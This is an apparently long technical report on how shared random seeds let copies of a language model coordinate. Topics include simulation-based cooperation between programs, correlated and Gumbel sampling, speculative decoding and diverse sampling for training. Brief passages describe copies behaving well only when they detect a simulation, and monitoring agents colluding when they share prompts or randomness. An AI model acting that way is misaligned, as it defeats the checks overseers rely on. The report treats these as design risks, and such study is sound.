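|---|---|---|
| Copies 2 and 3 share | 6, 6, 6 | 6, 3, 9 |
| Copy 2 keeps, copy 3 shares | 3, 11, 3 | 3, 8, 6 |
| Copies 2 and 3 keep | 0, 8, 8 | 0, 5, 11 |

If copy 2 is the only copy to keep its results, its client's payoff rises from 6 to 11. The payoff drops to 8 if copy 1 responds with a penalty or copy 3 responds by keeping its own results. It drops below the 6 from sharing only if both respond, which lowers it to 5.

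Suppose copy 1 simulates only copy 2 and sees it keep. Copy 2 may have kept unprovoked, or in response to a simulation in which copy 3 kept. If copy 1 guesses wrong, it takes 3 points from the innocent client and gives them to the guilty one. Cooper and colleagues prove that this problem remains whatever probabilities the copies use to choose whom to simulate.

### A shared sequence that sets the depth

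Their solution gives every program the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each client also chooses a policy, a rule that turns a record of earlier rounds into an action. The program then works as follows:

1. It finds the first number below ε and counts the numbers before it. The count is the depth, T.
2. If T is 0, it applies its policy to an empty record and acts.
3. Otherwise, it runs every player's program, including its own, on the sequence with the first T entries removed. The remaining sequence starts with the number below ε, so the simulated programs all find a depth of 0 and act at once. Their actions form round 1 of the record.
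4. It does the same with T − 1 entries removed to get round 2, then with T − 2 removed, and so on until it has removed only one entry.
5. It applies its policy to the record of all T rounds and acts.

For example, suppose ε is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04, 0.81. Two numbers come before the first one below 0.1, so the depth is 2. Copy 1's policy is to do nothing until somebody keeps, then penalize the client whose copy kept first. Copy 3's policy is to share until somebody keeps, then keep. Client 2, hoping to profit, has submitted a program that shares at depth 0 and keeps at any greater depth.

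- **Round 1, sequence 0.04, 0.81, …** The simulated programs find a depth of 0. Copy 1 does nothing, and copies 2 and 3 share.
- **Round 2, sequence 0.35, 0.04, 0.81, …** The simulated programs find a depth of 1. Copies 1 and 3 simulate round 1 and see no trouble, so copy 1 does nothing and copy 3 shares. Copy 2 keeps.
- **The real choice, sequence 0.62, 0.35, 0.04, 0.81, …** Copies 1 and 3 have both rounds on record and see that copy 2 kept first. Copy 1 penalizes client 2, and copy 3 keeps. Copy 2 keeps too, so the payoffs are 0, 5 and 11.

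Client 2 gets 5 instead of 6. It would have got 11 at a depth of 1, because the others would have seen only round 1. The depth is 0 with probability 0.1, 1 with probability 0.09 and greater with probability 0.81, so client 2 averages 0.1 × 6 + 0.09 × 11 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.64. A program that starts keeping at some other depth gains 5 at that depth and loses 1 at every greater one, which lowers its average if ε is below 1/6.

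The simulations all stop together because removing entries from the front leaves the 0.04 in place for every program to find. Cooper and colleagues prove that the programs also finish with probability 1 when their thresholds differ. For example, if copy 3's program used 0.03 instead of 0.1, it would read past the 0.04 to a later number.

The programs can take a very long time to finish unless they save their results. At depth T, each of the three programs would start 4ᵀ − 1 simulations, which is 15 in the example and about a million at depth 10. Most of these are repeats, because there are only three programs and T shortened sequences, which makes 30 different simulations at depth 10. Cooper and colleagues prove that without saved results, the expected running time is infinite if at least two programs have thresholds below 1/2. With saved results, it is finite and grows only polynomially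 with 1/ε, as long as the policies are quick to compute.

A program can't detect that it is being simulated, because a sequence starting with 0.35 could just as well be the real one. This holds only if nobody knows the real sequence when the clients submit their programs. If client 2 knew that it started with 0.62, it could submit "keep if the first number is 0.62, otherwise share". Its program would share in every simulation and keep in reality, for a payoff of 11.

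In this game, the seed never changes what cooperative copies do, since they cooperate at every depth. It does make them simulate the same number of rounds and get the same record, so they agree on whether anyone deviated and who did it first.

### Which payoffs the programs can reach

Cooper and colleagues prove that, for any number of players, programs of this kind can reach any average payoffs in equilibrium if some joint distribution of actions, correlated or not, produces those payoffs and each player gets strictly more than its minimax payoff. The programs must all use the same, sufficiently small ε. This result covers everything in Tennenholtz's theorem except cases where a player gets exactly its minimax payoff.

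A shared random sequence also makes possible payoffs that require correlation. In the game where two assistants must agree on a morning or an afternoon meeting, independent choices can yield the clients at most 0.75 each if their payoffs are equal. With a shared sequence, the copies can propose the morning at even depths and the afternoon at odd ones. The seed then coordinates their actions as well as their simulations, so they always agree. If ε is 0.1, they choose the morning 53% of the time, and the clients average 1.53 and 1.47.

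Without a shared sequence, each program has to pass its own random numbers to the programs it simulates. The programs still halt, but their records no longer match. For example, copy 2 may keep in copy 1's simulation while everyone shares in copy 3's, and neither simulation shows what copy 2 will do with its own random numbers.

This matters most when a punishment needs two players at once. In another of Cooper and colleagues' examples, three pirates split 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If only one steals, that pirate gets 14 and the others get nothing. If two pirates hire a lawyer, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does, but one lawyer can't stop a thief. Pirate 1 can submit a program that finds the first number below ε in the shared random sequence and steals if the next number is less than 3/4. Removing entries from the front of the sequence doesn't change which number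 that is, so in any one pirate's simulations, pirate 1 either always steals or never does.

With a shared sequence, both other pirates would see pirate 1 steal whenever he actually did, unless the depth was 0. With separate sequences, each sees him steal at most 3/4 of the time, independently of the other and of what he actually does. He averages 10.75 if they hire lawyers whenever they see him steal and about 10.66 if they steal instead, both more than the 10 he gets by cooperating.

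Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, programs that interact only by running one another can't sustain a payoff of 10 for each pirate. The proof assumes that the programs don't punish each other by refusing to halt. Programs that compare one another's source code could sustain that payoff, since each pirate's minimax payoff is at most 9. Exactly which payoffs simulation can reach without shared randomness is an open question.

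More simulations help in some games. Suppose copy 1's client has 3 points, which copy 1 can keep or send. Sending doubles them to 6, and copy 2 can keep all 6 or return 4. If copy 2 keeps all 6 with probability q, and copy 1 sends only after seeing it return 4 in one simulation, copy 2's client averages (1 − q)(2 + 4q). This is 2.25 when q is 1/4, compared with 2 if copy 2 always returns 4. If copy 1 runs two simulations with separate random numbers and sends only if copy 2 returns 4 in both, copy 2's client averages (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which is highest when q is 0. This works because copy 2 doesn't need to simulate copy 1.

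The loss disappears in games with additively separable payoffs, where each player's payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on one player's action. Average payoffs in such games don't depend on whether the actions are correlated. Cooper and colleagues prove that, in these games, programs with separate sequences can reach all payoffs that are feasible with independent strategies and give every player strictly more than their minimax payoff.

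The game with one punisher belongs to this class. If copy 2 keeps with probability q, each of the others sees it with probability at least q(1 − ε). Client 2 gains 5q and loses at least 6q(1 − ε), so keeping still leaves client 2 worse off if ε is below 1/6. The Prisoner's Dilemma with shared search results is also separable. The server game is not, but cooperation still holds there. If copy 2 pushes with probability q and copy 1 independently pushes with the same probability in response, client 2 averages 6 − 3q − 3q², which is never more than 6.

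### Whether copies of a language model fit the assumptions

Cooper and colleagues suggest that the programs could be prompts that people write and language models interpret. Copies of one model already have the same weights, so the clients would only have to exchange prompts and give each copy a tool for starting other sessions. Clients may not want to exchange prompts that contain private instructions. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, note that in practice one may only be able to query a deployed model without seeing inside it, or may know only which model family an agent belongs to. Querying a model is enough to simulate a copy if the model answers using the same prompt that the real copy will use.

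Clients could also have copies write short programs that act for them. These are much easier to exchange and rerun than sessions of a large model. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) studies language-model agents that play repeated games through such programs, and reports that the agents write code to analyse the opponent's program.

The algorithm also needs a program to do the same thing whenever it gets the same input. A hosted model may not, because server load can change its answers even at temperature 0. Suppose each simulated action has a 1% chance of being wrong. Three copies at a depth of 9 simulate 27 different actions, so the chance of at least one error is 24%. A policy that punishes the first deviation in the record could then penalize an innocent client. Cooper and colleagues mention that policies could punish for a limited time instead, which would reduce the damage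 from errors without preventing them.

Control over the random numbers is the hardest condition to meet with an ordinary sampler seed, because the seed is a single number that the copy can't read or shorten. A developer could put the sequence in the prompt as a context seed and have ordinary code find the depth, remove entries and save results, calling the model only to apply the policy. The model's own sampling would still add private randomness. In the algorithm, a simulated program that uses private random numbers returns a special mark instead of its action, and the policies in the proof punish that program. Daniel Filan, the interviewer in AXRP, objects that players would find it hard to agree on this rule, since they may consider their use of random numbers their own business. Oesterheld calls the point reasonable and says that punishment may be unnecessary where private randomness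 does little harm. He adds that a player might want private randomness to choose a password, for example.

Simulated copies must also be unable to tell that they are in a simulation. If the real prompt includes today's date or numbered sequence entries, and the simulated prompt doesn't match, a copy could behave well only in simulations. The simulated tools must also look real without having real effects. A simulated copy that can send real requests to the server could crash it before the real game starts, and a copy that notices its tools are fake knows that its choice doesn't count.

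The clients must agree on the sequence and the threshold too. One difficulty, raised on AXRP, is that there are many public sources of random numbers and no obvious way to settle on one. Clients who don't trust each other could build the sequence from their own numbers, using a method in the appendix to Cooper and colleagues' paper. Each client puts a random string of bits in its program, and every program combines the strings by writing 1 where an odd number of them have a 1 and 0 elsewhere. For example, 1011 and 0110 give 1101. As in the coin toss by simultaneous announcements, the result is fair if at least one client's string is uniformly random and the others choose theirs without seeing it. The combined string then seeds an ordinary random number generator. A finite string allows only a finite number of depths, and a program that recognized the greatest depth could safely defect there.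 Cooper and colleagues hope that long strings make this impractical.

Developers don't always want copies to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues consider agents that are supposed to check each other's work but could collude instead. Their experiments use a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation represents collusion, and programs that knew more about each other could sustain more cooperation. A developer who relies on copies to report each other therefore has reason to keep them from reading each other's prompts or sharing a random sequence.

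## The same seed under different prompts

Copies that work together rarely receive identical text. One copy's prompt may name client A and the other's client B, or one copy may have read a file that the other hasn't. The copies therefore compute different probabilities for their next token, and sharing a sampler seed makes them agree only some of the time. How often they agree depends on how far apart their probabilities are and on how the software turns random numbers into choices.

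### The distance between two sets of probabilities

Suppose two copies must name the same file format: CSV, JSON or XML. Copy 1's prompt mentions a program that can't read XML, so copy 1 picks CSV or JSON with probability 1/2 each. Copy 2 picks each of the three formats with probability 1/3.

The total variation distance, d, is half the sum of the differences between the two sets:

d = ½ × Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|,

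where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that copy 1 and copy 2 give to option i. In the example, d is half of 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3, which is 1/3. The distance is 0 if the copies have the same probabilities and 1 if there is no option that both might choose. Sudan, Tyagi and Watanabe (2019), in *Communication for Generating Correlation*, use an equivalent definition: the largest gap between the probabilities that the two copies give to any group of options. Copy 1 picks CSV or JSON with probability 1 and copy 2 does so with probability 2/3, a gap of 1/3.

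Copies that keep to their own probabilities can't agree more often than 1 − d. The probability that both choose option i is at most the smaller of pᵢ and qᵢ, and these smaller values add up to 1 − d. In the example, the limit is 1/3 + 1/3 + 0 = 2/3.

In general, the copies have to communicate to reach the ceiling. Copy 1 draws a format and sends copy 2 its choice and all its probabilities. Copy 2 accepts choice i with probability qᵢ/pᵢ, or always if qᵢ is larger than pᵢ. If it rejects the choice, it draws from the options to which it gives more probability than copy 1 does, in proportion to the difference. In the example, copy 2 accepts with probability 2/3 and otherwise chooses XML, so it still chooses each format a third of the time.

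If copy 2 always adopted copy 1's choice, the two would always agree, but copy 2 would never pick XML. The ceiling therefore applies only when each copy must keep its own probabilities, as it does when the copies share only a sampler seed.

### What shared random numbers can guarantee

Without communication, each copy knows its own probabilities and the shared random numbers, but not the other copy's probabilities. Bavarian, Ghazi and colleagues (2016), in *The Optimality of Correlated Sampling*, study this problem, which computer scientists call correlated sampling. Several researchers had found versions of one procedure for it, and Thomas Holenstein seems to have been the first to state the problem for general distributions. With that procedure, two players agree with probability at least

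(1 − d)/(1 + d),

however many options there are.

| Distance d | Ceiling with communication | Guarantee without communication |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

The players disagree with probability at most 2d/(1 + d), which is less than twice the minimum, d.

Bavarian and colleagues prove that no procedure can offer a better guarantee in terms of d alone. Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2025) give a shorter proof in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*. Suppose there are three copies and three formats. Each copy rules out a different format and is equally likely to pick either of the other two. Any two of the copies are at distance 1/2, so a pair that communicated could agree half the time. If two pairs agreed at the same seed, all three copies would have chosen the same format, which is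 impossible because one of them has ruled it out. So at most one pair agrees at each seed. The three pairs' chances of agreeing therefore add up to at most 1, and at least one pair agrees no more than 1/3 of the time, which is (1 − 1/2)/(1 + 1/2).

The proof concerns the worst pair, so a procedure designed for a narrower class of cases can do better. Bavarian and colleagues describe one that Ronald Rivest found for two players who each choose evenly from a list of options. The lists must be the same length, share exactly one option, and together include every option. If each list has five of nine options, Rivest's players agree 1/5 of the time, the highest rate possible, compared with 1/9 under the general procedure. To use it, copies would have to know in advance that their lists overlap in this way.

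### Two ways to use the shared numbers

The sampling method described earlier lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1. If both copies use it with the same random number, they agree half the time in the file-format example, because they both choose CSV if the number is below 1/3 and both choose JSON if it is between 1/2 and 2/3.

This method doesn't guarantee that copies with similar distributions will usually agree. Suppose there are eleven options, copy 1 chooses evenly among options 1 to 10, and copy 2 chooses evenly among options 2 to 11. The distance between their distributions is only 0.1, but the copies never agree, because copy 2 always takes the option after copy 1's. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which describes a way to verify a provider's model outputs, rejects this sampling method, partly because it weakens the match between two models' draws.

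Daliri and colleagues compare two better procedures. The first, Weighted MinHash, works as follows:

1. Each option gets one unit of a line, so with three options the line runs from 0 to 3.
2. Each copy shades the left end of every unit, over a length equal to its probability for that option.
3. Both copies go through the same list of random numbers between 0 and 3. Each copy stops at the first number that lands in one of its own shaded stretches, and takes that option.

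In the example, copy 1 shades 0 to 0.5 and 1 to 1.5. Copy 2 shades 0 to 0.33, 1 to 1.33 and 2 to 2.33. Suppose the list begins 2.7, 1.42, 0.2. The first number, 2.7, is outside every shaded stretch. The second, 1.42, is in copy 1's JSON stretch but outside copy 2's, so only copy 1 stops there and picks JSON. The third, 0.2, is in copy 2's CSV stretch, so copy 2 picks CSV.

The stretches that at least one copy shades have a total length of 4/3, and those that both shade have a total length of 2/3, so half the time both copies stop at the same number and agree. The rest of the time one copy stops first, and the other sometimes picks the same format later by luck. This raises the chance of agreement by 1/12, to 7/12. However, a copy needs, on average, as many random numbers as there are options, which is 100,000 numbers per token for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

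The second procedure is Gumbel sampling:

1. The copies share one random number uᵢ between 0 and 1 for each option i.
2. Each copy computes −ln(uᵢ)/pᵢ for every option, using its own probabilities and skipping any option whose probability is zero.
3. It takes the option with the lowest result.

Software usually does an equivalent calculation, adding −ln(−ln uᵢ) to the logarithm of each probability and taking the highest total. The added term follows the Gumbel distribution, which gives the method its name.

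In the example, each copy finds its options equally likely, so it takes the one with the highest random number. If the numbers for CSV, JSON and XML are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, both copies take JSON. If they are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, copy 1 takes JSON and copy 2 takes XML. They differ only when XML has the highest number, which happens 1/3 of the time, so they agree 2/3 of the time.

For any two sets of probabilities, Daliri and colleagues prove that the chance of agreement under Gumbel sampling is

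Σⱼ 1 / Σᵢ max(pᵢ/pⱼ, qᵢ/qⱼ),

where j runs over the options that both copies might choose. In the example, the inner sum is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 for CSV and also for JSON, so the formula gives 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3.

| How the copies draw | Chance of agreement in the example |
|---|---|
| Independently | 1/3 |
| One common number, probabilities laid end to end | 1/2 |
| Weighted MinHash | 7/12 |
| Gumbel sampling | 2/3 |
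| Ceiling with communication | 2/3 |

Gumbel sampling does at least as well as Weighted MinHash for every pair of distributions, and with only two options it always reaches the ceiling. With more options it can fall short. The three copies that each rule out a different format still agree only 1/3 of the time in each pair. If copies can exchange a few short messages, another of Daliri and colleagues' protocols gets them arbitrarily close to the ceiling. One copy sends its choice and the probability it gave that choice, and if the other rejects it, the two test replacements together. This takes far less communication than sending a full list of probabilities.

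Many operators already use the better procedure, sampling with Gumbel noise. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) reports that most modern serving programs, including vLLM, sample this way. Copies run with the same seed on such a program can therefore share the noise at each output position, even if their prompts differ.

### Guessing a large model's tokens

Engineers can generate text faster by making two models choose the same token more often. A large model normally needs a full pass through its network for every token. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. It keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects, so each pass produces more tokens when the models agree more often.

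Independent draws work poorly here because, as *Trees from Marginals* (2026) points out, they can differ even if both models are the same. In the standard method, the small model passes its probabilities to the large one, which accepts each guess with probability 1 − d. But the large model's text then depends on which small model made the guesses, so an operator who updates the small model gets different text from the same seed.

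Daliri and colleagues avoid this by giving both models the same Gumbel noise. The large model's choice then depends only on its own probabilities and the noise, so the small model affects the speed but not the text. They tested the method on a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, using models with 9 billion and 2 billion parameters to guess its output. When asked whether a class of very hard computing problems can be solved approximately, the large model gave the same eight-word answer with either small model and with none. With the standard method, its answer changed with each small model.

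Daliri and colleagues also measured agreement between the largest and smallest of these models at 32 positions in the answer to each question, drawing 20,000 samples per position. The models agreed more often with Gumbel sampling than with Weighted MinHash, and the rate with Gumbel sampling was often close to 1 − d. Both methods usually exceeded the guaranteed rate. The paper gives no figure for speed, but if d is 0.2 and the small model guesses far enough ahead, the standard method yields five tokens per check on average, while a method that only met the guarantee would yield three.

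*List-Level Distribution Coupling with Applications to Speculative Decoding and Lossy Compression* (2025) extends the idea to several guesses for each position. *Speculative Coupled Decoding for Training-Free Lossless Acceleration of Autoregressive Visual Generation* (2025) uses shared Gumbel noise in image generation and proves a lower bound on agreement that is close to 1 − d. *On the SPOT* (2026) applies the idea to diffusion language models, which can fill in tokens out of order, and proves that the guesses don't affect the distribution of the final text.

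Two copies of one model whose prompts differ only in a client's name will probably have next-token probabilities closer to each other than those of a 27-billion-parameter model and a 2-billion-parameter model. A shared seed should therefore make the copies choose the same next token almost as often as their probabilities allow.

### Long outputs

Two copies that usually agree on single tokens can still produce different long texts. If they agree on each token with probability 0.99, they write the same 200 tokens with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. At 0.999 per token, the probability is about 0.82.

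After the first difference, agreement becomes less likely for two reasons. First, the copies are now continuing different text. If one has written "use a" and the other "use the", their probabilities for the next word may be far apart. Second, the same word may come at different positions in the two texts. If copy 2's sentence is one word longer, the noise that influences copy 1's choice of "CSV" influences a different word in copy 2's text.

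De Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore (2025), in *Waste Not, Want Not*, tried to correct the second problem. Their simpler method uses the same Gumbel noise for both outputs at each position. In their other method, each word in the vocabulary keeps its noise from one position to the next, and only the word just written gets a new value. The software rescales the other values so that the output still follows the model's probabilities. A word with a high noise value therefore keeps its advantage until the copy writes it, even if the two texts are out of step.

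They took 300 questions, had another model reword each one, and scored how similar in meaning the answers to the two versions were.

| Model | Independent draws | Same noise at each position | Recycled noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 72.0 | 78.6 | 80.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, base version | 71.2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained to follow instructions | 85.6 | 86.8 | 87.4 |

The gain was smallest for the model trained to follow instructions, the kind developers normally use. In a test of style with Mistral 7B, two answers to different coding questions matched 67% of the time on whether they used Python and 50% of the time on whether they began directly with the code when the draws were independent. With recycled noise, both figures were 73%. A developer whose copies must write in the same language would still need to name the language in the prompts, and de Mijolla and colleagues warn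 that their method doesn't guarantee consistency.

In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) worked out random numbers that would have led a model to write a particular student's essay, then reused them with a prompt asking for a version that deserved a different score. The new versions averaged 0.39 and 0.48 in similarity to the originals on two sets of student writing, where 1 means identical text. The prompts contained the original essays, so the similarity didn't come from the random numbers alone.

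### When the prompts are identical

Rounding differences between batches can also make copies with the same prompt and seed diverge, because they create a very small distance d between the copies' probabilities at each token. To check whether a provider is running the model it advertises, Karvonen and colleagues rerun the model on the provider's text with the same seed and compare the tokens. More than 98% of tokens matched in tests that included different graphics processors. This is a per-token rate, because each comparison uses the provider's text up to that point. Two copies that matched at 98% per token and wrote freely would produce the same 200 tokens only about 2% of the time.

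Rounding changes a choice only when two tokens are nearly tied. *MarginGate* (2026) confirms this for models that always take their most probable token. It restored repeatable output by rechecking only the near-ties, which made up 15% of steps on one model and 19% on another. The experiments did not include random sampling. With Gumbel noise, the relevant near-ties would be between the tokens' scores after the software adds the noise.

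The more general remedy is arithmetic that gives the same result for any batch, but it has slowed servers by widely varying amounts. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a slowdown of about 34% in SGLang, while *CoRun* (2026) measured cuts of up to 74% in the amount of text a server can produce. According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single request for repeatable output can slow every other request in its batch, and in one test it cut the server's output by 56%. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a much faster method, which fixes the few settings that made the software switch routines when the batch changed, instead of replacing all the fast routines. Its time per token was 1.04 to 1.17 times normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the repeatable modes that serving programs already offered.

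An operator with its own servers can therefore make identical copies write identical text with modest overhead. Exact arithmetic helps much less if the prompts differ, because the difference in prompts usually changes the probabilities far more than rounding does.

### One shared number for the final choice

In most matching tasks, the copies only need to make the same final choice, so a developer can apply the shared randomness to that choice and let the rest of the text vary.

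Suppose two copies each write 200 tokens of reasoning and then choose a file format. Copy 1 gives CSV, JSON and XML probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and copy 2 gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so the total variation distance is 0.1. Suppose also that with a common sampler seed the copies agree on each token of reasoning with probability 0.99, and that once they differ, their texts no longer line up token by token and the noise in one copy's final choice is unrelated to the noise in the other's.

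| Where the copies share randomness | Chance of the same format |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.36 |
| In the sampler, at every token | 0.43 |
| In the final choice only | 0.88 |

In the second row, the copies' reasoning matches throughout 13% of the time, and they then agree with probability 0.88. The rest of the time they agree with probability 0.36, the same as with separate seeds. In the third row, the software stops each copy just before it names a format, reads the probabilities of the three formats, and applies Gumbel sampling with one shared random number per format. Differences in the copies' earlier wording then affect the choice only if they change those probabilities.

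The software must attach the numbers to the formats themselves, because a sampler seed attaches noise to tokens, whatever they mean in a particular prompt. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) shows that when a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters answered different multiple-choice questions with one seed, the seed pushed its answers toward the same letters. The shares of A, B, C and D varied 11.8 times as much between runs as they would have by chance, compared with 1.03 times for independent draws. If option A is CSV in one copy's prompt and JSON in the other's, a seed that favours "A" pushes the copies toward different formats.

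A developer who can't read the model's probabilities can use a context seed instead, by writing a random ranking of the formats into both prompts. Each copy takes the first format on the ranking that suits its task. If copy 1 can use CSV and JSON and copy 2 can use all three, they disagree only when XML comes first, so they agree 2/3 of the time. In general, the chance of agreement is the number of options that suit both copies divided by the number that suit at least one, as Daliri and colleagues note for Gumbel sampling with equally likely options. In the earlier example with eleven options, the chance is 9/11. This is much safer than having each copy number its own suitable options and take the one at the same position, because the copies in that example would then never agree.

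A shared number also can't change the choice if a copy's reasoning has already ended with "so I will use JSON", because its probability for JSON is then close to 1. If the reasoning always ended this firmly, and settled on each format with the probabilities above, the copies would agree only 36% of the time, however the software drew the final word. The prompt should therefore ask each copy to list the formats that would work, without choosing one, and ordinary code can then apply the ranking.

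By the averaging argument, some fixed ranking does at least as well as a random one if the copies share a goal and face no opponent. For example, if the copies rank the formats alphabetically, the one that can use CSV and JSON and the one that can use all three would both always choose CSV.

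## How developers use common seeds, and what accidental ones cost

Copies of a model can share a sampler seed by accident. Suppose a program starts ten servers, each running its own copy from the same default seed. If all ten receive the same prompt, the developer pays for ten answers but gets little more than one distinct answer. Developers also share random numbers on purpose, for example to spread copies over a model's possible answers or to compare two models with fewer samples.

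### Duplicate samples

How easily duplicates arise depends on the serving software's defaults. vLLM's older engine set no seed unless the operator supplied one, so two runs at a temperature above 0 gave different answers. The newer engine defaults to seed 0, and operators can't switch the seed off because, according to vLLM's documentation, different worker processes sometimes have to sample the same outputs, as in speculative decoding.

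A server uses successive numbers from its random number generator, so repeated requests with the same prompt normally get different answers. But ten servers that all start from seed 0 use the same sequence of numbers, so they give the same answers if they receive the same requests in the same order. A program that puts the same seed in every request can cause duplicates even on a single server.

verl, a library for training language models by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), avoids the problem. According to verl's *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, each replica of the server adds its own number to a common seed. If the seed is 42, replica 0 starts from 42 and replica 3 from 45. The replicas then produce different samples, but a developer can still repeat the whole run. Exact repetition works only when the model answers in a single turn. If it calls outside tools,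 the calls take varying amounts of time, and requests reach the server in a different order on each run.

A limited search found no published account of duplicate samples spoiling a training run, so it is unclear how often this happens. Duplicates do lower the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose a developer lets ten copies attempt a problem and keeps any answer that passes a test, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89, if the attempts are independent, but only 0.2 if they are identical.

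Shared randomness weakens any arrangement that relies on copies to judge independently, including majority voting. If 11 copies each answer a yes-or-no question correctly with probability 0.7, the majority is right 92% of the time when their random draws are independent and 70% of the time when they are identical.

Separate seeds don't make copies fully independent, because the copies still have the same weights and tend to fail on the same questions. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 50% of the time on the other half, for an average of 70%. A majority vote of 11 copies with separate seeds is almost always right on the easier half but still right 50% of the time on the harder half, so it averages only 75%. On questions where each copy is right 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 25%, while 11 copies that all gave the same answer would still be right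 40% of the time.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, has a model attempt one problem several times and measures each attempt's reward against the group's average. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) point out in *QuasiMoTTo* that a group gives no training signal if its attempts all succeed or all fail. Eight identical attempts therefore never give a signal, while eight independent attempts that each succeed with probability 0.2 include both successes and failures 83% of the time.

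### Spreading copies evenly

The usual remedy is a separate seed for each copy, but independent copies still repeat themselves by chance. A developer can reduce the repetition further by choosing random numbers that keep away from each other. Vilnis, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Arithmetic Sampling*, do this with one random number for the whole group. For ten copies, numbered 0 to 9, the method works as follows:

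1. The software draws a random number b between 0 and 1.
2. Copy i gets the point b + i/10, minus 1 if the total is 1 or more.
3. Each copy uses its point to pick its first token from the probabilities laid end to end.
4. The copy measures how far along the chosen token's stretch its point lies, as a fraction, and uses the fraction as its point for the next token. It continues in this way to the end of the text.

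For example, suppose the first token has three options with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a copy's point is 0.74. The point falls in the second option's stretch, from 0.5 to 0.8. It lies 0.24/0.3 = 0.8 of the way along, so the copy uses 0.8 to choose its second token. A single number therefore fixes the whole text, and copies don't have to communicate while they write.

The ten copies always split 5, 3 and 2 over those options. The points are 0.1 apart, so whatever b is, five of them land in a stretch of length 0.5, three in a stretch of 0.3 and two in a stretch of 0.2. Independent draws would give this split only about 8.5% of the time. Each copy still chooses the options with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, because its point is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each copy needs its own index as well as the common number, but the sampling software can apply both without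 putting either in the prompt.

The spacing has to be exactly 1/N for N copies. Vilnis and colleagues' formal definition uses 1/(N + 1), which would put ten copies 1/11 apart and let the split vary. But their proof that the method can estimate an average without error uses 1/N, as do Li and colleagues. With 1/N spacing, no text whose probability is below 1/N can appear twice.

Li and colleagues prove that no such scheme can raise the chance of at least one success above kp, where k is the number of attempts and p is each attempt's chance of success. This is because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their chances. The table shows what this means when p is 0.2.

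| Attempts | Identical | Independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.89 | 1 |

Evenly spaced points reach the limit if all the successful texts lie next to each other on the line from 0 to 1, but those texts may be spread out. In the worst case for ten copies, the successful texts occupy ten intervals, each 0.02 long and spaced exactly 0.1 apart. The copies then all succeed or all fail together, as they would with identical seeds.

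Li and colleagues came close to the limit in experiments with Qwen models of 0.8 and 2 billion parameters on arithmetic puzzles, mazes, Sudoku and a pattern-finding task. Evenly spaced points matched the success rate of independent draws with 25% to 47% fewer attempts. The answers were at most 280 tokens long, and in such compact formats different texts usually give different answers. In long reasoning, copies could spread out over different wordings of the same idea, a case Li and colleagues leave to future work.

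Earlier tests on ordinary text found smaller gains. Vilnis and colleagues generated sets of English-to-French translations and took the best one in each set, judged by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. With sets of ten, the best translation averaged 46.62 with arithmetic sampling and 45.90 with independent draws. Beam search, which builds several high-probability texts side by side and compares them after every token, reached 47.0 but requires constant communication between processors. The average translation was about as good with either kind of sampling, as expected, because arithmetic sampling doesn't change each copy's probabilities. With 16 samples, it also cut the standard deviation of estimates of a model's average score by about half.

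In *Quasi-random Multi-Sample Inference for Large Language Models*, Amballa, Parashar and colleagues (2024) applied arithmetic sampling to voting. Each model wrote 40 chains of reasoning per question and gave the most common answer. Compared with independent draws, this raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 4.75 percentage points for Gemma-7B and 3.25 for Llama-2-7B. On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the gains were 0.1 and 1.05 points, respectively. Amballa and colleagues suggest that diverse reasoning matters less when there are only five options.

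Even spacing would remove chance from a vote if all the texts leading to one answer lay side by side on the line. Of 11 copies that are each right with probability 0.7, seven or eight would always be right, so the vote would never fail. At a probability of 0.4, only four or five would be right, so the vote would always fail. In practice, the texts that reach the same answer are scattered along the line, so the result still depends partly on chance.

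The method also speeds up training. Li and colleagues ran GRPO with groups of eight on mazes and Sudoku puzzles that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts but no more than one time in eight on average. Training with spread-out samples reached the same success rate in half as many steps because fewer groups contained only failures. If a problem's success rate is exactly 1/8, eight independent attempts include at least one success 66% of the time, while eight ideally spaced attempts always include one.

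Formulas that assume independent samples need changing, however. GRPO compares each attempt with the average of its group, and this comparison is slightly biased because spaced attempts are related to one another. Li and colleagues think this may be why a looser scheme, which divides the line into eight equal sections and draws one random point in each, worked better in training than an evenly spaced grid. Developers also often estimate the success rate for four attempts by taking every group of four from a larger batch. With eight evenly spaced points, only the two groups of every second point are valid.

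### Comparing two models on the same random numbers

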